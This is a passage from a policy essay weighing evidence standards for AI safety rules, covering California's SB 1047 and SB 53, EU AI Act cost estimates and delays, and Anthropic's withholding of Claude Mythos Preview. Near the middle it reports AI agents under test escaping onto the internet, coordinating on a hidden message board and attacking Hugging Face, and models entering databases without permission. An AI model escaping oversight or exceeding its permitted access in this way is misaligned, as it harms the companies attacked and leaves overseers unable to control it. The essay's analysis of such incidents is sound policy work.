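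Business groups made broader claims. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) called the customer checks "industry-killing". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the United States' lead in technology. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

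Neither Lofgren nor Newsom estimated these losses in dollars. To show that companies do withhold products, Lofgren cited Meta, which had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of what she called the EU's precautionary rules. This is a real example of forgone benefits, but the EU laws were different from SB 1047 and much broader. There was about as much direct evidence that developers would leave California as there was that their models would become dangerous.

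### The letters and the veto

Lofgren's central complaint was that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, while there was ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, harms the bill largely did not address. She also wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. Developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether their systems could cause critical harm, so the bill relied on guidance that did not yet exist.

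One of these complaints weakens the other. If nobody has a test that would reveal a dangerous model, the failure to find such a model is weak evidence that none exists. The lack of tests is a good reason not to make developers pass them, but it doesn't suggest that the danger is small.

On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom with similar concerns. The legislature then amended the bill. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that there was still no "evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time." They preferred federal controls on the physical tools that people need to make weapons, since somebody in another state could publish a model that California had restricted. Although they opposed the bill, they praised its new public reporting requirements,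 which they thought would help clarify the "true risks" of frontier models.

Newsom's objections were narrower than Lofgren's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, because small specialised models might be equally dangerous, while large models would face strict rules even for basic tasks. He also rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

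A trajectory analysis, which studies where AI abilities are heading, can justify action before anyone is hurt. Newsom was therefore asking for a lower standard of evidence than Lofgren, who wanted signs of the harm itself. Newsom didn't say what result would have been enough. In a statement, Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and denied that the bill lacked empirical evidence.

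### The evidence-first argument

The case for waiting goes well beyond one bill. Put in its holders' own terms, it runs roughly like this:

1. The benefits of AI are concrete. People already have them, and more are arriving.
2. The catastrophic harms are speculative. They have not happened, and nobody can say how likely they are.
3. Early rules are badly aimed and hard to remove.
4. Regulators will know more later.

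Governments should therefore leave AI development alone until they have strong evidence of harm, and use existing law against the harms that do occur.

The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* contrasts "speculative fears" with "tangible and growing benefits". It counts delay itself as a harm, because slowing down self-driving cars or medical tools leads to deaths.

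In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain can check how often it rained on past days with that forecast, but there is no comparable record of worlds that built artificial general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not act on such estimates, and they reject the precautionary principle.

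This objection is equally serious for anyone who wants to ban a technology because experts put the risk at 10 percent and for anyone who says the risk is too small to bother with, since that is also an estimate. If no estimate is meaningful, nobody knows whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, and the default applies. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a further reason for making freedom to develop the default, which the other two premises are meant to supply.

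Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established companies and suppresses experiment. An essay in Lawfare gives the example of Elisha Otis's elevator, which caused panic despite many successful demonstrations and was then heavily regulated. The essay argues that when technology outpaces lawmakers, regulating too early is a more damaging mistake than continuing to study the technology. Lofgren and Eshoo had a related worry, that the few giant firms covered by SB 1047 would gain influence over the regulator and use it against smaller rivals.

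Dean Ball, a co-author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Wiblin that "we just don't know enough yet about the shape of this technology" to govern it. He fears that the wrong rules would lock society into a bad arrangement and might cause the outcome they were meant to prevent. An article in The Dispatch applies the idea of a real option from finance, since a legislature that waits can still regulate once it sees where problems arise.

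That option is worth much less if the information stays inside companies that have no duty to share it.

### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues, computer scientists at MIT and the Canadian research institute Mila, dispute the premise that evidence will emerge if governments wait, because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Outside researchers could have learned a lot from such a report, but Microsoft had little to gain from writing it.

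Companies can also have legal reasons not to look for danger. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may create evidence for a future lawsuit. A careful company may therefore prefer not to keep records unless it has a duty to.

Some harms are also harder to study than others. Testing whether a language model makes openly racist statements is fairly easy. Detecting subtle bias in the words it associates with different groups is harder, and measuring effects on a whole society in a laboratory is harder still. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure a model's safety mostly measured its general ability. A rule that requires strong evidence before action therefore favours acting on the harms that are easiest to measure, which may not be the most dangerous.

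A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. The same could happen with AI if a failure is rare and very large.

They also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print a sentence from the 2024 letter to Newsom beside a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but by 1965 researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was denying it. That history shows that companies will dispute good evidence, but not that a government should act on weak evidence. Nobody in 2024 had evidence about AI catastrophes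 as good as the evidence about cigarettes.

Their criticism is more effective when people demand evidence without saying what would be enough. In a 2024 article, seventeen researchers asked that risks "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They proposed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues reply that these milestones are too vague to tell when they have been reached, and that a published database of AI risks arguably reached the first one already. They also found that five of the seventeen had ties to AI businesses that were not disclosed in the article. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

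Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter supporting SB 1047, has reversed the demand for evidence by asking for strong evidence before anyone dismisses the risk. This is Rudner's point about the seriousness of mistakes, since wrongly dismissing a catastrophe could do far more harm than an unnecessary safety protocol. The argument is weaker when the safety measure requires a large sacrifice. Bengio's demand can quite easily justify a published plan and an audit, but a ten-year ban would also need some positive evidence, because the ban itself would cause large and irreversible losses.

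### Affirmative safety

A stricter proposal, which Akash Wasil and colleagues named affirmative safety in 2024, puts the whole burden of evidence on developers. A regulator would set a maximum level of risk, and a developer would have to show, through a safety case, that its model stays below that level. The evidence could include the model's behaviour in tests, studies of its internal workings and records of how the developer trained it. The developer would also have to show that it can protect the model from theft and respond to an emergency.

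Sachs found that American chemicals law rewards companies for not investigating whether their products are harmful. The proposal would remove that incentive for AI developers, but for many dangers, no developer could yet meet the standard.

Suppose the regulator allows a model's safeguards to fail on at most one dangerous request in 10,000. If testers make 30,000 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and none succeeds, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below the limit. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, the chance that all 30,000 attempts would fail is (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5 percent. Automated tools can easily run that many attempts, but the result is informative only if the attempts resemble those of real attackers and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Regulators most want to limit the chance of a catastrophe, and testers cannot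 measure that through 30,000 trials.

Opponents of SB 1047 relied heavily on the point that a strict duty to prove safety would, for now, work as a ban. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected in June that the draft would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training began. No developer could honestly guarantee that for a general-purpose model.

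The final bill did not require developers to guarantee safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that the standard had become reasonable care, the ordinary common-law standard, under which nobody has to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. The California Chamber of Commerce still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" in September. The complaint no longer matched the bill's wording, but it had some basis. A court would decide what had been reasonable only after something had gone wrong, and with no accepted tests to point to, a cautious company might have held back more than the law required.

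Supporters of affirmative safety can accept that a strict standard works as a ban and argue that a ban is right for systems that could kill millions of people. They then need to account for the benefits that the ban gives up. Alternatively, they can set the standard at what current tests can show. The safety case then becomes a careful record of what nobody knows, which has some value but gives much less assurance than people would expect from the word "safety".

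### Laws that produce evidence

If neither side can meet a high standard of evidence, a government can first aim to get better evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food packaging. In their view, scientific uncertainty can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they help reduce that uncertainty.

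They list fifteen measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and by outsiders, incident reports, and whistleblower protections. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

Other measures would help people outside the companies. Researchers testing how easily a model can be misused often have to bypass its safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who do this in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. Governments can also agree in advance on what they will do if particular evidence appears. People can support such a plan whether they expect dangerous abilities next year or in twenty years, because it takes effect only if that evidence appears.

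Crude definitions also do less harm in process rules than in substantive ones. Newsom had a point that computing power is a poor measure of danger, and a substantive rule with a bad threshold may keep a harmless model off the market. Casper and colleagues answer that if a rule only requires registration, the same mistake means unnecessary paperwork for some company.

They call that cost "practically negligible", which probably understates it. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed disclosures can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, and that compliance is burdensome. Reports may also lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues accept this, but say those laws would pass because the information had persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

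### What SB 53 obliges developers to disclose

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The expert group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around the group's advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

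*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles dangers from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must follow its framework, and if it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

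With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. They can black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, which addresses part of R Street's objection.

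| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes its report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the incident clearly raises the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, in most categories only if someone suffers harm |
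| Highest penalty on a developer | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 gives up fewer benefits than a restriction would because it doesn't withhold models from anyone. A developer that has tested its model and written up the results can release it the same day, so patients and programmers don't have to wait for a regulator. Most of the large developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so the extra work was limited. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praises the law on similar grounds, arguing that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and that requiring approval before release would not.

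The difference is large even with rough numbers. Suppose SB 53's paperwork costs a developer $5 million a year, and an accident would cause $1 billion in damage, about the smallest property loss that the law treats as catastrophic. The paperwork is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least half a percentage point. A three-month delay that costs $2 billion would not be worth its cost even if it completely removed the danger of an accident that size.

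But disclosure reduces the danger only if legislators, customers or the companies act on what they learn. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. Its highest fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

### How the premises have fared

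Both sides accept that AI has concrete benefits, but the evidence-first argument depends on the benefits that a particular law would take away. Medical tools and self-driving cars count against SB 1047 only to the extent that the bill would have delayed them. Its protocols and audits would have delayed little. Its liability rules might have discouraged some open-weight releases, and Lofgren's concern on this point deserved serious consideration.

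The premise that the harms are speculative was a reasonable description of the evidence in 2024, but it has held up less well since. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that hypothetical risks have become serious, documented concerns, such as models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. In the best-known case, in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack.

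Wiener told Mission Local that the critics had been wrong. He was right that loss of control was not science fiction. But the attack caused no mass casualties, and a model's ability to break into a company's servers does not show that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The 2024 dispute over that danger has changed little. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

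The attack was also a test of SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators in August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under the law. In 2025 legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The reporting rule was supposed to supply evidence, but legislators had made harm a condition of reporting in those categories, so a near miss of the kind that aviation regulators learn from could go unreported.

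Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which seems likely but not certain. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and it did not require anyone to be hurt. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that this one did. The ban on risky releases wouldn't have helped, because it exempted reasonable testing and the agents escaped during a test.

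The history of the two bills partly supports the premise that early rules are badly aimed. SB 53's first big failure came from aiming too low, which is not the mistake Dickinson and Ball chiefly warn about. Newsom also signed SB 53 with the same computing threshold he had criticised a year earlier. Casper and colleagues argue that a crude threshold matters less for disclosure than for a restriction, which would explain his decision, but the decision also suggests that the threshold was never a sufficient reason to veto everything in SB 1047. California has so far only added to its AI safety rules, so whether they are hard to remove is untested. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and each copy makes a shared mistake harder to correct.

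Regulators knew more in 2026 than in 2024, as the evidence-first argument predicted. But they learned about the attack on Hugging Face mainly because OpenAI chose to disclose it and to let outside investigators in. OpenAI limited those investigators to an 18-day window, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

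Regulators who wait learn faster if somebody has a duty to collect evidence, so the premise that they will know more later supports laws like SB 53 and most of SB 1047. The same premise counts against the part of SB 1047 that forbade releases, because a court would have had to judge "unreasonable risk" with tests that barely existed. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. In September 2026 California adopted laws on independent audits and assessments of AI, which the governor's office described as the first such standards in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits starting in January 2026.

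## The EU AI Act and official estimates of what safety rules cost

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published an estimate of the AI Act's costs with its proposal in April 2021. In the dispute over SB 1047, neither Lofgren nor Newsom estimated what California stood to lose.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, whereas California's SB 53 selects models by the computing power used to train them. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine. It is also high-risk if it has certain uses in listed areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that in education, the rules cover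 systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Software that plans the school timetable is not high-risk.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists the provider's duties under the Commission's proposal. The provider must use suitable training data, keep detailed technical documentation, and ensure that the system is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how it designs, tests and corrects its products. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets the rules and register it in an EU database. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system.

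Developers therefore have to provide the evidence, but under the proposal most would also judge it themselves, through internal checks. Outside assessors would mainly examine product safety components and systems that identify people remotely in public places.

### What the Commission compared

In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law. The costs below are its maximum estimates for 2025.

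| Option | Compliance | Verification | Protection of safety and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | None | No better than baseline |
| 2. Separate laws for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate | Partly better |
| 3. Duties for high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million | Better |
| 3+. Option 3 with voluntary codes for other systems | As option 3, and up to €3 billion if others volunteer | Slightly above €100 million | Better |
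| 4. Duties for all AI systems | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion | Much better |

The cost figures started from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, carried out for the Commission. They estimated how long each duty would take for an average AI system, which they assumed cost €170,000 to develop, and priced the time at €32 an hour. Most of the experts at a workshop said this hourly rate was too low for AI specialists.

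The estimated cost of all the duties together was about €29,300 per system, or 17 percent of the development cost. The Commission's own figure was much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000. It excluded €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a company has to make sure its product works even without the law, and €7,764 for human oversight, because the user pays for that. This left about €10,800 for data, documentation and information. The Commission then subtracted roughly a third, for work it assumed companies would do without the law.

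The Commission put the cost of compliance at 4 to 5 percent of a system's development cost, although €7,000 for compliance is barely over 4 percent of €170,000 for development. The upper forecast for EU investment in AI in 2025 was €65 billion, so covering every system would cost about €3 billion. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million. That total excludes human oversight, which the Commission expected to cost each user €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

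### Benefits without a figure

The draft assessment gave almost no figures for the benefits of the rules. A table from it, attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), gives the costs in euros but marks "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable". Higher trust and wider use of AI were "not directly quantifiable", meaning that calculating them would require far more data or many assumptions.

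The Commission therefore used plus signs to rate the options on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence with other policies and proportionality. It chose option 3+. Option 4 would protect people best, but the Commission judged it disproportionate because most of the extra systems it covered posed little risk and their customers needed little reassurance. Option 3+ did better than option 3 mainly because companies with borderline systems could voluntarily follow a code of conduct.

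This choice implies rough limits on how much the Commission valued the benefits. It must have valued the protection from the high-risk duties at more than their cost of €200 million to €600 million, and the extra protection from covering all AI systems at less than the extra cost of at least €3.4 billion. The comparison of options doesn't include a break-even analysis, which would have made these limits explicit.

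The Commission could have put a partial monetary value on some harms. It cited reports that a British speech recognition system, meant to catch cheating in English exams, had led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. At €20,000 a person, an arbitrary and surely low figure, the damage for 7,000 people would be €140 million, more than the lowest estimate of the Act's compliance cost. Nobody knows whether the Act's duties would have prevented that error, but a few calculations like this would have given readers some idea of how much harm the duties had to prevent to justify their cost.

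The Commission considered products that might never be sold because of the rules. Its example was recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that in this case the right to non-discrimination prevails over the lost economic activity. That is a fair answer for software that makes its money by breaking the law, but it doesn't address a small company that can't afford the paperwork for a lawful and useful product. The Commission thought such cases very unlikely, because the added costs were small and the European market was large.

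The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's draft assessments, concentrated on costs. It gave the first draft a negative opinion in December 2020, partly because the draft didn't show how large the costs were or whether they would keep small firms out of the market. It approved the second draft but complained that the cost levels still weren't clearly justified or sourced. The Board didn't ask for an estimate of the benefits in either opinion.

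### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, published a far higher estimate in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent and that a small or mid-sized firm would pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk system.

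The €31 billion is easy to reconstruct from the support study, whose higher forecast put EU investment in AI at about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025. Seventeen percent of that is €31 billion. But the calculation treats every AI system in Europe as high-risk, and it assumes that no company already does any of what the Act requires. CEPS objected to both assumptions. The study's own figures show how much each one matters:

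| Assumption | Compliance cost, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems covered, no existing compliance | €31.3 billion |
| 35 percent covered, no existing compliance | €11.0 billion |
| 10 percent covered, no existing compliance | €3.1 billion |
| 10 percent covered, some existing compliance | €2.4 billion |

The 35 percent comes from Mueller, who told Tech Monitor that sectors with high-risk uses made up to that share of the European economy. The Commission replied that the Act covers particular applications, not whole sectors. The Commission seems right, and even Mueller's share would give only about a third of the headline figure. But Mueller also called the 10 percent arbitrary, and even according to the study, the actual proportion is unknown.

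They also argued about work that companies do anyway. When the Commission said that firms already had to make their systems accurate to sell them, Mueller answered that, if so, this "undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission replied that safety and rights could not depend on companies' good will. Mueller had a point about the accounting. If a company already does what the law requires, the law adds no cost and prevents no harm there, so an allowance for existing practice should reduce the estimated benefits as well as the costs. The law still matters for companies that don't already comply, and their costs are closer to the full amount.

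CEPS's argument about small firms was weaker. It suggested that Mueller had reached €400,000 by simply adding a set-up cost to a yearly maintenance cost. The support study adds the same two costs and gets €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. For 50 employees, the upper figure is about €319,000. How much these figures matter depends on how many firms lack such a system. Commission staff thought that most AI companies already had one and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that start-ups would have to build one from scratch before they could enter the market.

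Neither estimate includes most of the forgone benefits. The support study's researchers acknowledged that companies would bear a cost from waiting for certification before launching a product, but they didn't estimate it. They also left out outside legal advice, for which they found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. ITIF excluded slower adoption of digital technology and the departure of entrepreneurs from Europe, which it called unquantifiable.

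The method can count a lost product as a saving. Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid high-risk AI, which the researchers noted would lower the total cost of compliance. If a company abandons a diagnostic tool because of the Act, it spends nothing on complying, and the estimate leaves out the patients who would have used the tool.

### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and many of its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

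Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing, now have until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The amendment also added prohibitions that start on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

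The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards, which turn a phrase like "human oversight" into something an engineer can check. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were available, with a delay of at most 16 months, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). The final law sets fixed dates instead, so if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to postpone again. Even the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

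In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission also estimated that businesses could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. But that figure covers changes to data and cybersecurity law as well as AI law. Based on the Commission's 2021 estimates, delaying all the high-risk duties by 16 months would save businesses at most about €800 million, and they would only be postponing some of that spending.

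The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. It predicts that several of the amendments will create loopholes and legal uncertainty. It also warns that looser rules could strengthen the large foreign companies that already dominate the market.

People lose some protection during the delay. Someone rejected by a hiring system in 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the Commission argued in 2021 that this is often not enough, because the person probably doesn't know an AI system was involved and can't easily prove what it did. Some of the loss may also outlast the delay. Article 111 of the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly, so a later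 start exempts more systems.

### The standard of evidence for a delay

The effect of a missing benefit estimate depends on how people interpret it. Almost every safety rule fails if they treat the benefit as zero, because every rule costs something, and almost every rule passes if they treat it as unlimited. The figures in the 2021 assessment were biased against the Act, since they left out the whole value of prevented harm but only part of the cost. The Commission proposed the Act anyway, because it judged the benefits important and the cost low. When it later proposed delaying the duties, it gave the savings in euros but no figure for the lost protection, so the missing estimate favoured the delay.

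The original duties had a full impact assessment, which the Scrutiny Board sent back once. The omnibus proposals, which included the postponement, came with a *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) instead. The Jacques Delors Centre pointed out that Parliament could still request an impact assessment for the companion proposal on other digital laws, but by then the AI amendment was in final negotiations.

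There are decent arguments for requiring less evidence to justify a delay. It is temporary, and the duties had never applied, so nobody lost a protection they already had. Checking whether the standards existed was also much easier than forecasting discrimination across a continent. However, the Act was already law and its starting date was set. If that date was the default, those who wanted to change it had to supply the evidence. They showed that companies weren't ready, but did not quantify the harm that the 16-month delay might allow.

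Some in industry wanted evidence of harm before any strict rules applied. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, wrote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that there was "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight" of European makers of machinery and medical devices. These products already have to meet EU safety law, so the argument is stronger for them than for hiring software, which had no comparable safety checks.

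In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino asked for a European study of the Act's benefits as well as its costs. The Act was meant to supply some of the data. In 2021 the Commission planned to judge the law partly by counting serious incidents and recalls, which providers would have to report. These reporting duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the delay probably postpones much of this evidence too.

The EU could have kept registration and incident reporting on the original date and postponed the rest. The support study put the registration fee at only €200 per product, though companies would still have needed the unfinished guidelines to know which systems to register.

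## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Lawmakers in California and Brussels argued over how much evidence a safety rule needs, but for most models the developer still decides alone whether to release and how much evidence that decision requires. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made two such decisions. In May 2025 it added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out a danger, and in April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it had found a danger in testing.

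### The precedent of Claude Opus 4

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. In 2025 it set out AI Safety Levels, each a package of protections, and every Claude model until then had launched at level 2. Level 3 added stronger defences against theft and against people using a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied once a model reached a set threshold of ability, or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below that threshold.

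When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed level 3 safeguards, but it applied them anyway. Co-founder Jared Kaplan explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than the novice could make alone. He said Anthropic wasn't claiming to know this, but "we can't rule it out."

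"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of evidence than "has been shown". Suppose a company counts a danger as ruled out when its probability is below 5 percent and as shown when it is above 95 percent. A model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous gets safeguards under the first standard but not the second. By the break-even formula, acting at 5 percent makes sense if a missed danger is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting for 95 percent makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 19 times as bad as a missed danger, which is hard to believe when the danger is a biological weapon and the safeguard is a content filter.

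A false alarm would have done little harm in this case because Opus 4 stayed on sale to everyone. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block a narrow class of weapons-related content. The classifiers used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft, and most customers would never notice them. Anthropic could also remove the protections if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

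The same reasoning becomes dangerous when the measure means giving up large benefits, since no test rules out every risk. It also depends on who defines the threshold. Anthropic said it had ruled out any need for level 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, and hadn't publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the promise, but outsiders still couldn't check what Anthropic had ruled out.

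### What the tests of Mythos Preview found

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Defenders mostly need to find vulnerabilities, while attackers also need exploits, which used to take rare skill to develop.

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 24 February 2026. Over the following weeks, its researchers tested how well the model could hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that it did far better than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model. Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took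 control of ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 took control of none.

Two other findings suggest that people without security training or large budgets could do harm with the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way overnight to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and uncovered several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

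Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their reports, to prove later that the reports had existed. The British government's AI Security Institute did test the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field where abilities were already rising quickly. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* noted that the institute also found the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

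### Why Anthropic refused a general release

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the announcement, attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named exploits in particular, and were most concerned that the model could combine several small weaknesses into a complete attack.

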